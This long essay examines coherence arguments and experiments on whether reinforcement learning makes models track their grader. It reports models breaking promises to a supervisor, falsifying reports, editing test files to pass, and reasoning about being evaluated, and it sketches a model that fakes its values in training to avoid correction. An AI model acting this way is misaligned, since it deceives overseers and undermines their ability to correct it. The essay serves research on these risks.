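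The account is less credible for policies that succeed at long and varied tasks. These policies need detailed knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes, and a habit tied to an irrelevant cue, such as the colour of a wall, will lose reward once the cue varies. Whether a recommender would use such knowledge to manipulate its users depends on the motive it acquired in training.

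## What coherence arguments establish

The third premise of the counter-reply is that training, or the system's own reasoning, removes damaging inconsistencies, so a capable system's motives won't stay in conflict. Coherence arguments provide the theoretical support for this premise. An agent is coherent if its choices fit one stable set of preferences, whatever those are, and the arguments try to show that an incoherent agent will lose things it values. Philosophers mostly use these arguments to claim that rational people ought to have consistent preferences, while AI safety researchers have used them to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have consistent preferences.

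### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and pays a trader $1 to swap A for C. It then pays $1 to swap C for B, and another $1 to swap B for A. It now has the item it started with and is $3 poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, sets a stricter standard for such examples. The agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. If it didn't know, the loss might come from ignorance about later offers and not from its preferences.

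Decision theorists call a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and no worse in any other. Refusing every swap dominates going round the cycle if the agent cares about money and doesn't enjoy trading for its own sake.

### The expected-utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem about consistent preferences. It concerns choices between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. The theorem uses four axioms:

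- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a mixture of X and Z to a mixture of Y and Z with the same probabilities.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

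An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ.

An observer can construct u from the agent's choices. Suppose A is the best outcome and C the worst, and set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. If the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, then u(B) = 0.7. The agent should therefore prefer B to a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of A and a 40 per cent chance of C. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

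People often violate the independence axiom. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If u($0) = 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 · u($1m) is greater than 0.10 · u($5m), and the second implies the reverse, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both choices.

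The theorem does not involve trading or losing money. Anyone who uses it to predict how AI systems will behave has to argue separately that violating the axioms leads to losses, and that advanced systems will avoid those losses.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that any behaviour is compatible with expected-utility maximization. Every policy maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy would take after a given history and 0 to every other action. For example, a robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

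The same construction makes the agent in the money pump coherent, since it might value that particular sequence of swaps. In an everyday version from Grace (2021), *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a traveller pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris and come back, so the airline has not exploited them.

Shah concluded that coherence alone does not imply goal-directed behaviour (roughly, consistently acting to make certain outcomes more likely). In the discussion below Grace's essay, he clarified that he thinks the coherence argument works if we assume that an agent cares about something fairly simple. He rejects only the inference that a superintelligent system must care about something.

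Defenders can get the missing assumption from training. Reinforcement learning that scores outcomes gives lower scores to policies that waste effort going in circles, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that values circular trading for its own sake. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on what the grader measures, not on the expected-utility theorem.

*What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes another answer to Shah. Any system is efficient by some measure invented to fit it, but not every system uses money or energy efficiently. Coherence arguments are therefore nontrivial once we choose a measure that matters for some independent reason.

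For example, suppose a model divides ten minutes of reasoning between two problems, and its score on each is the square root of the minutes it spends. It spends nine minutes on the first and one on the second, and scores 3 and 1. No other division would raise one score without lowering the other, so the choice is not dominated. At this division, more time would raise the first score at a rate of 1/6 point per minute and the second at 1/2 point per minute, so the model behaves as if a point on the first problem were worth three times as much as a point on the second. The choice is coherent, but if the grader adds the two scores, it does not maximize the training signal, because the best division is five minutes each, for a total of 4.47 instead of 4.

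If we instead measure efficiency by total reward, a policy that wastes nothing is an optimal policy. The third premise then adds nothing to the first, which is already that training approaches the reward optimum. The third premise is a separate claim only if the agent has preferences of its own that could conflict.

### How inconsistency could disappear

Grace replies to Shah that coherence can change how likely a behaviour is without ruling it out, and that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences and beliefs as well as its behaviour. She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. The second couple will probably settle their dispute and drive off. Similarly, an observer may be able to describe an agent's behaviour as coherent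 even though its motives conflict in a way that will later change the behaviour.

Her AI example is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. If the assistant cares only about gym access and money, it has spent at least $1 a week for nothing.

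Grace describes three ways such losses could lead to coherence: the agent may reform itself, the processes that produce it may select for coherence, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She develops the first and expects the others to work similarly.

Grace's reference page for AI Impacts, *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists four conditions for self-reform. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely loss must be large enough to get its attention, the loss must motivate it to become coherent, and it must be able to change its own preferences. A language model might detect a conflict in its written reasoning, but it normally can't edit its own parameters. It could still adopt a rule for the rest of the task.

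Selection by developers can remove an inconsistency that the agent never notices, but it does so directly only if the inconsistency lowers reward. Suppose a policy goes round the three-swap cycle half the time and refuses to trade the other half. Each swap lowers its reward by 0.05, so the full cycle lowers it by 0.15. At the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β, the odds of going round the cycle are multiplied by exp(−0.15/β). The cycle's share therefore falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent at β = 0.05, and to about three in ten million at β = 0.01. But if the grader checks only which item the agent holds at the end, both behaviours get the same reward and the cycle's optimal share stays at 50 per cent.

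Competition pushes agents toward coherence if someone can profit from their inconsistency or if waste itself puts them at a disadvantage. An agent that starts with $100 and loses $3 per cycle of trades can afford only 33 full cycles. But money pumps usually require a trader who knows the agent's preferences and makes the right offers in the right order. Few environments contain such a trader, although a system that deals with many strangers may eventually meet one. Ordinary waste is more common, as when one part of a system undoes another's work.

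Grace does not claim to know how strong these pressures are. She notes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution much longer. In their exchange, she and Shah largely agreed that an agent with weak goals has some reason to pursue them more consistently. They also agreed that this does not explain how a system with no goals would acquire one, and that the pressure might be substantial for any agent with weak goals or only for those already nearly coherent.

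In the same discussion, Richard Ngo raised the more basic difficulty that nobody has a satisfactory account of what an internal preference is in a real agent, and Grace's tentative definition relies on how the agent tends to behave. He compared expected utility to the health points that keep a video-game character alive. Someone could prove theorems about health points, but they would help little in designing an artificial liver. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would be a major advance to prove that doctors should prioritize patients as if the patients had health points. Ngo accepted that this could help doctors decide whom to treat first, but he still doubted that utility functions are the right concept for understanding how a mind works. His objection applies directly to shards, since researchers can't yet inspect a network and list the preferences that would need reconciling.

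### Preferences with gaps

The money pump at the start of this section involved circular preferences. An agent can also violate the axioms by having no preference between some options. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has shown such an agent must lose anything.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer one of them if a dollar is added to it. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. If so, the agent has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

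The agent prefers the egg with an extra dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but can't rank either against the album (B). It starts with A+ and knows it will be able to swap A+ for B, and then B for A.

| First offer | Second offer | What the agent ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A+ | None | A+ |
| Takes B | Keeps B | B |
| Takes B | Takes A | A |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and end up with A when it could have kept A+, but its preferences do not force it to. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ refuses A and keeps the album.

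Thornley proves that the rule never forces the agent to take a worse option over a better one, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X in order to choose later between Y and Z. The rule could force a worse choice only by excluding Y for being worse than X and leaving only Z, which the agent considers worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X. But the agent would have turned down X only if at least one of Y and Z were no worse than X, so this case can't arise.

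Gustafsson objected that the rule makes the agent's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. When the agent holds the album and can swap it for the egg, A+ is gone, so he sees no reason why its earlier availability should matter. Thornley replied that this may be a good objection to the rule as a standard of rationality, but his claim is about what advanced AI systems will do. A system could follow the rule whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

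The assumption of transitivity may also be harder to justify than it looks. *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, a paper in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, argues that any plausible decision theory for incomplete preferences will violate transitivity if it obeys the simple principle that an agent shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse. It also argues that the money pump against intransitive preferences is more serious than the one against incomplete preferences. If so, Thornley's proof might not apply to agents with incomplete preferences.

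Thornley notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness. So does the complete class theorem, which shows that a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. Shah thinks leaving this assumption unstated is harmless. Thornley disagrees, because coherence arguments are supposed to establish completeness.

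One respondent in *What do coherence arguments actually prove about agentic behavior?* disputes some of Thornley's details but accepts a similar conclusion. The classic theorems derive expected-utility maximization from properties that powerful agents do not obviously have. The respondent adds that no known theorem covers agents that are only approximately coherent, and that real systems would be approximately coherent at best.

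Training may fill gaps in preferences that coherence arguments allow. A reward is a single number, so it ranks any two outcomes that receive different scores. If the grader gives the egg 0.6 and the album 0.5, training will push the policy towards the egg, whether or not the policy began with a preference. Gaps can survive where rewards tie or where training never offers both options. Developers might also preserve gaps on purpose. Thornley thinks they could train agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, so that the agents would not give up anything to prevent a shutdown.

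### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

John Wentworth had earlier suggested treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function and a veto, so that the committee makes a trade only if no member objects. In 2023, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such a committee would do better by agreeing in advance to set aside some of the vetoes, and that doing so would lead it to act like a single utility maximizer.

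Suppose, for example, that a committee has two members and expects one of two offers, each with a 50 per cent chance. The first offer would raise member one's utility by 3 units and lower member two's by 1. The second would do the reverse. If each member can veto, the committee rejects whichever offer comes and both members get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit. Both prefer the agreement, and a committee that follows it behaves as if it maximized the sum of their utilities.

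Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell had considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, in which the agent judges each trade separately and any member can veto it. He agreed that this rule can lead to avoidable losses. For example, an agent that starts with A may refuse to swap it for B, even though it could then swap B for A+. An agent that compares whole plans would notice that the two swaps turn A into A+. Sami Petersen also argued, against Wentworth, that agents with incomplete preferences need not be vulnerable to such losses.

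The committee example supports a position between these two, in which foresight can make preferences more complete without necessarily making them fully complete. An agent that gave the first member anywhere between one third and three times the second member's weight would accept both offers. The agreement therefore rules out extreme weights but does not settle on one. It leaves open whether the agent should accept a third offer that gives the first member 2 units and takes 3 from the second, because that depends on whether the first member's weight is more than one and a half times the second's. If the agent planned for a wider variety of offers, it would have reason to narrow the range further.

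### Values that depend on context

Some researchers sympathetic to shard theory doubt that intelligent systems tend towards strong coherence, meaning that they choose every action to maximize one fixed utility function over states of the world. Like Turner, they point to evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced mammals with several separate drives, such as fear, play and friendship. These drives vary in strength with the situation and change with experience. Most people would probably refuse a pill that made them maximize a single simple utility function, because they would give up much of what they now care about. On this view, an agent with changeable values would refuse such a change for the same reason.

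The refusal is a reasonable way for the agent to protect its values, so it does not show inconsistency. Defenders of coherence reply that varied influences can still produce coherent choices. A person who is cautious at work and playful at home, for example, need not be open to exploitation. One of an agent's influences might be a habit of checking whether a plan gives up resources for nothing, which training could reinforce like any other habit.

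Grace, arguing the opposite side, makes a similar concession. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent if it really cares about the day. Likewise, the invented recommender that shows polarizing posts only to people who discuss politics late at night has a coherent policy if it cares about those users in particular. It still loses 0.10 clicks for every other user, so training on clicks would push it to change. Values that depend on context can therefore be consistent with each other and still conflict with the training signal.

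Long tasks provide a stronger argument for some coherence. A system that keeps changing what it is trying to build will not finish a month-long software project, so developers who want such projects done will select against systems that do this. But they select for consistency within a task. A model could pursue one aim throughout a project and a different aim in the next because its instructions differ. That would be enough for many useful jobs without requiring one goal that covers everything the model does.

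Becoming fully coherent also takes effort. A system might have to think much longer to rank every pair of options, and filling gaps in its preferences carelessly could make them circular, which would leave it vulnerable to money pumps. People who want to achieve more usually study, earn money or make useful contacts, and spend little time reconciling their values. A capable system with limited computing power would have similar reasons to remove the conflicts that seriously hinder it and tolerate the rest.

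### Value systematization

Values can become more coherent without anyone losing money. In 2023 Ngo named one such process "value systematization", in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. Some philosophers do this when they start with separate judgements about lying, theft and promises and conclude that all of them follow from a duty to reduce suffering. The broader value then applies to cases the original judgements did not cover, and it may overrule some of those judgements.

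This gives shard theory a way to explain how habits could become a general goal. Suppose training has taught a coding model to make tests pass, write readable code and answer politely. The model might come to see all of these habits as ways to get a high score, as ways to help the user, or as ways to be a good engineer. If each interpretation leads to the same behaviour on the training tasks, each earns the same reward.

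Which goal the model settles on could depend on which concept it already represents most simply or which habit was strongest when it began to generalize. If it settles on helping the user, its values will have become more systematic without becoming directed at reward.

Systematization can also make a small initial difference matter more. A habit of making tests pass affects coding tasks, but if it developed into a general aim of getting high scores, it could affect everything the model does. Similarly, a recommender that merely favored posts with many clicks might not take users' opinions into account at all. If its habits became part of a broad aim of increasing clicks, it would have a reason to look for new ways to get them, including changing what users believe.

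### Coherent pursuit of the wrong goal

Coherence alone does not establish the fourth premise, that a capable system's goal will be the training signal or something that tracks it. Coherence constrains how an agent's preferences fit together, but many different goals meet that standard. Grace expects an agent that resolves conflicts among its preferences to end up with preferences close to its original ones. In her example, an agent that has no settled view on whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin.

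An invented coding example shows how this can leave a policy far from the reward optimum. A model has to weigh fixing bugs against keeping a program fast. In one file it makes a fix that slows the program by 15 seconds. In another it rejects a fix that would slow it by 11 seconds, although it has no preference about which file a bug is in. Making only the second fix would remove the same number of bugs and save 4 seconds. If the model resolves the inconsistency by valuing every fix at 12 seconds, it will make only the second fix.

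Now suppose the grader treats each bug as equivalent to 3 seconds of running time.

| Value the model places on a fix | Fixes it makes | Score relative to making no fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between files | The 15-second fix | 3 − 15 = −12 |
| Always 12 seconds | The 11-second fix | 3 − 11 = −8 |
| Always 3 seconds, like the grader | Neither | 0 |

Becoming coherent improves the score from −12 to −8 but does not gain the other 8 points. Because the second and third models are equally coherent, only pressure from the training signal favours the third over the second, not pressure towards consistency.

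Grace suggests that AI systems will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points and clicks, and will come to pursue them more consistently and shrewdly. This gives the fourth premise some support. If a recommender's habits already concern clicks, making those habits more consistent could produce a goal very close to its training signal. But the premise would then hold because of what training had already taught the recommender to care about. The same process would lead an agent whose habits concern good workmanship to pursue good workmanship more consistently.

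Further training could still correct the model that values every fix at 12 seconds, since it loses reward on every such task. But a coherent agent may have a reason to prevent this. Suppose the model predicts that training will lower its valuation to 3 seconds. It can avoid the change by acting during training as if its valuation were already 3. By its own standard, it loses 1 second of value each time it refuses an 11-second fix. If it refuses 1,000 of these fixes in training and then makes a million similar ones after release, it gives up 1,000 seconds of value and gains a million. Turner's argument that a robot would avoid its reward button uses similar reasoning.

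Incentive analysis would correctly predict this model's behaviour in training, but not after release. An agent whose habits still conflicted might be easier to correct, because it would not reliably carry out a plan to protect any of them. Greater coherence could therefore work against the fourth premise if it develops before the model's goal matches the training signal.

Coherence alone does not produce this behaviour. The model must also care about what happens after training, expect its actions to affect how training changes it, and be able to tell training from release. An agent that cares only about the current task can be perfectly coherent and have no interest in preserving its goal. The model must also meet all these conditions before training moves its valuation from 12 seconds to somewhere near 3.

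## Does more reinforcement learning make models track the grader?

Coherence arguments leave the fourth premise open, so researchers have to test whether trained models' goals track their training signal. This is difficult because a model whose goal is to satisfy its grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave differently only when they believe that what the grader rewards differs from what the developers intended.

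In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published an experiment that creates such a conflict. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) changed what models believed about their grader and measured how much their behaviour shifted to match. It mainly studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at several checkpoints of its training.

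### Implanting beliefs about a grader

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt may not change a capable model's belief about it. The model may not believe the statement, or may take it for a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, was told that the grader's and users' preferences conflicted, recognized this as a test, and wrote its code in the style users preferred.

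Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of documents that treat an invented fact as true, and researchers then train the model they are studying on those documents. For each invented preference of a grader or another authority, they used about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The documents described the preference but did not show AI systems acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

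The first set of preferences concerned Python style. A programmer can build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a list comprehension, put text in single or double quotes, and write code that recovers from errors or stops at the first one. The researchers chose these features because neither option is generally the correct one.

Implanting one preference at a time did not work, because a model could treat one party's preference as evidence of another's. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that a European law favoured list comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and began writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model that cares only about its users might follow a grader's preference because it takes that preference as evidence of what users want.

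To remove this ambiguity, the researchers put two authorities in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another authority D, such as the developers, prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same study, define the grader gap as

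gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − rate_f(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f),

where rate_f is the share of a copy's outputs that have feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with the other authority. To average over several features, the full paper uses the difference in log-odds, log(rate/(1 − rate)), because a feature that already appears in 95 per cent of outputs has little room to rise in percentage points.

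Suppose the log-odds of f are b + w_G·g + w_D·d, where b represents the model's existing habits, g is 1 if the copy believes the grader prefers f and −1 if it believes the opposite, and d is defined the same way for the other authority. The log-odds gap is 2(w_G − w_D). Habits cancel out, but so does any influence the two authorities share. The gap therefore measures only the grader's influence relative to the other authority's, and it would be zero both for a model that ignores the two authorities and for one that follows them equally.

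### Testing the method on known loyalties

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models when they already knew whom each one was trained to please. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they told the model to act for that authority in a setting where the three conflicted, and kept the examples in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning in those examples so that pleasing the authority looked like its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the results.

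On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader favored the grader over users by 81 percentage points when choosing between comprehensions and loops. On three other sets of coding tasks, the method also worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader over users.

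The researchers attribute this failure to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and other tests showed that the user version had learned its loyalty least well. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The user version did favour users more than the original model did, as it should have. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for finding which authority a single model favours. The documents may also have made one authority more believable than another, but comparing versions avoids this problem because the bias would affect both.

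### Four checkpoints of o3

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints from a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. They used four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, which they expected to have little influence. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict, for a total of 144.

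They tested the copies on 14 coding evaluations. Four were the task sets from the earlier check, which included short Python problems and longer programming exercises that the model solves using tools. The other ten combined coding with a test of the model's alignment, such as an opportunity to falsify a compliance report or switch off a monitor. They compared only the style of the code, not what the model did about the report or the monitor.

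Averaged over the 14 evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew between the early and late checkpoints. The gaps between those three stayed small and changed relatively little. In the simple model, this means the grader's weight rose relative to each of the others. The fourth premise predicts this result if reinforcement learning teaches models to track whatever scores them.

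A similar pattern could appear if later checkpoints had learned the implanted facts from the documents more thoroughly. Every authority's weight might then double, which would double the grader gap but leave gaps that began near zero still near zero. Later checkpoints might also reason for longer, which would give them more chances to remember the documents. The researchers examined these and several other explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the increase.

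They put the probability that the average gap rose from the earliest to the latest checkpoint at 1.000 for every pairing with the grader. This figure accounts for chance variation in the sampled outputs but not for variation between training runs. They trained each copy only once, so another run might not show the same trend. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rate of comprehensions varied only between 82 and 86 per cent, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily.

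The trend varied considerably between evaluations and was clearest on the short Python problems and on a task that tempts the model to break a promise. On the longer programming exercises and on tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap clearly grew for some pairs of authorities, but for others the change was uncertain or slightly negative. The result on the programming exercises weakens the case for a general trend, because these exercises resemble ordinary coding work more closely than the short problems do. However, models sometimes fail to recall implanted facts in complicated settings, which may explain a small gap there.

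### Promises to a supervisor

Choosing a quotation mark has no ethical importance, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at all costs and OpenAI leaders who demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but a supervisor will grant it access only if it promises never to use the tool. The table shows the share of about 300 attempts in which the model made the promise and then broke it.

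| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants task completion | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would run unit tests that would fail if it gave up. It then made the promise and used the tool anyway, calling this explicit deception in its reasoning. The researchers picked this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often the model reasons this way. In a second test, where the model can avoid penalties by falsifying a regulatory report, the gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late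 one.

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before the researchers changed its beliefs, so learning that the grader rewards task completion made little difference. It became far more honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though the documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed. A model that tracks its grader can therefore behave well or badly, depending on what it believes the grader rewards.

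The experiment on promises has two weaknesses that the one on coding style does not. Its documents described situations much like those in the test, so the model did not have to generalize far. It also used only one pair of authorities, so the larger gap could mean that the grader's influence had grown, that the leadership's had shrunk, or both.

Neither experiment shows why a model follows the grader. A model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and both would produce the same gap. Factors they did not measure, such as OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave, could also influence the model more than the grader does.

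### Models trained to hack

For an independent test, Højmark and colleagues used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A model could pass these tasks by editing the test files, and both models learned to do this. Højmark and colleagues compared each trained model with its original version, using the same documents about coding style as before.

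For the choice between comprehensions and loops on short Python problems, the average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The gap also generally increased for the other features and tasks, except for Kimi K2.5 on the task involving a promise. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to seek reward faster and reasoned about it more openly, which fits its larger increase.

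The documents never mentioned editing test files. Learning that trick would not by itself explain why the models switched from loops to comprehensions when their beliefs about the grader changed. So training on one kind of exploit seems to have made them more responsive to graders in general. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, because it compares models before and after reinforcement learning and covers a behaviour that the training did not directly reward. But the tasks made cheating unusually easy, and a run with well-designed graders might have a weaker effect.

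### What o3 wrote about its graders

An earlier study, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), examined the written reasoning of models from the same o3 run. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario the model has been given. In one example, a model told not to use code for its calculations considers using it anyway, reasons that someone inspecting the conversation would see the code, and decides to obey.

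OpenAI published the results in March 2026. Metagaming became more common during the run, both on alignment tests and on difficult engineering tasks. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often. On the report-falsification test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

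The model's reasoning also depended on incentives. In one test, the model learned that scoring too high on a set of questions would prevent its deployment, and it wrote more about being evaluated as training progressed. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya reversed the rule, so that scoring too low would prevent deployment, this increase did not occur. If training had merely taught the model to mention evaluations everywhere, the mentions should have increased in both versions.

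More reasoning about graders did not lead to more successful cheating. The observed rate of successful reward hacking in the training environments stayed very low throughout. In a test where the model could lie to a safety board about its earlier survey answers, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but showed no significant net change. That rate rose in some other tests and stayed high in others. The researchers found no emergent misalignment in the tests they ran for it.

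Models may come to track graders even when cheating rarely succeeds. Training directly rewarded cheating in the Redwood Research models, but in the o3 run, reasoning about graders and responsiveness to them increased while successful cheating remained rare. Without cheating, a model might still benefit from working out what a grader checks, because this helps it give the answer its developers want. An accurate grader would not remove that benefit.

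Safety training between the late checkpoint and the released o3 had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming before and after | Misaligned actions before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | not stated |
| Questions on which a high score prevents deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent improvement on the last test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for the reasons its developers intended, or it may have learned to be honest on that test without writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. The Apollo and OpenAI experiment of July 2026 could in principle help because it measures behaviour without relying on written reasoning, but all its checkpoints came from before safety training.

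### What the reasoning shows

Written reasoning is often hard to interpret. In the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a co-author wrote that the model's rambling reasoning fits many incompatible explanations of its actions. The co-author added that even on ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs, the reasoning often dwelt on what the grader might check. Exceptions included very simple coding tasks and tasks where the user had explicitly permitted an otherwise worrying action.

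These exceptions suggest that written reasoning and behaviour can differ. Short Python problems showed some of the clearest growth in the grader gap, although simple coding tasks prompted little written reasoning about graders. A model may respond to a grader without mentioning it. The implanted documents may also have made graders unusually prominent in the model's thinking, so the comparison isn't exact.

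One critic has objected to the concept of metagaming itself, because whether a grader is part of the scenario depends on what whoever wrote the task intended, and a model can see only the text. That person may well want the model to consider how its work will be judged, since this clarifies what counts as a good answer. In one published transcript, a model is asked whether a passage is part of a process by which developers oversee it. It is hard to see how a model could answer that without thinking about who wrote the passage and why.

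The objection is a good reason not to treat every instance of metagaming as a sign of misalignment, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is not harmful in itself. The objection is weaker against the later experiment on implanted beliefs, where the model must choose between what the grader wants and what someone else wants.

The same critic accepts that models adapt to what they think graders want, but argues that they do so mainly in situations that resemble a graded exercise. In the critic's everyday work, recent coding models do not cheat. Their annoying habits, such as certain turns of phrase, persist even after the user explains that they are unwelcome. A model flexibly pursuing approval would drop a habit once it learned that the person judging it disliked the habit. The habits therefore look like the context-bound tendencies that Turner's account predicts.

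Other users disagree and report that models cheat fairly regularly in ordinary coding work. Neither group's reports are controlled measurements. But Højmark and colleagues also say that reward-seeking can vary between situations, so a model might rely on habits in casual conversation and reason about graders in a coding task that resembles its training. OpenAI's published figures from real use are consistent with this. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of a sample of internal coding conversations and in about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

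### Turner's criterion

The evidence that models track graders might seem to refute Turner, who predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. But his published criterion is demanding. He would accept that he was wrong if a credible publication described a system trained with reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. When it must choose between getting more reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting more reward, it takes the reward over 70 per cent of the time, across diverse tasks.
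2. This behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning. Instructions to maximize reward, or fine-tuning on examples of doing so, would disqualify the result.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

A model that breaks a promise in order to finish a coding task does not meet this criterion. It completes the task and expects a reward for it, so it never has to choose between the task and the reward. It deceives a supervisor to get access to a tool, but it does not interfere with the process that scores its work.

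The opposite condition of the same experiment comes closer. When the late checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise in only 9 per cent of attempts, although breaking it was the way to complete the task. This is consistent with choosing reward over task completion, but also with simply valuing honesty, and even the early checkpoint broke its promise in only 24 per cent of attempts. Again, the model did not try to influence the reward signal.

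A simpler test in the same study separates reward from the task more cleanly. A late checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. Across a wider set of tests with grader information in the prompt, two o3 checkpoints chose actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts, well short of 70 per cent. Because the two rates were similar, these tests give little sign of the upward trend seen with implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues consider tests of this kind less reliable, because models may recognize them.

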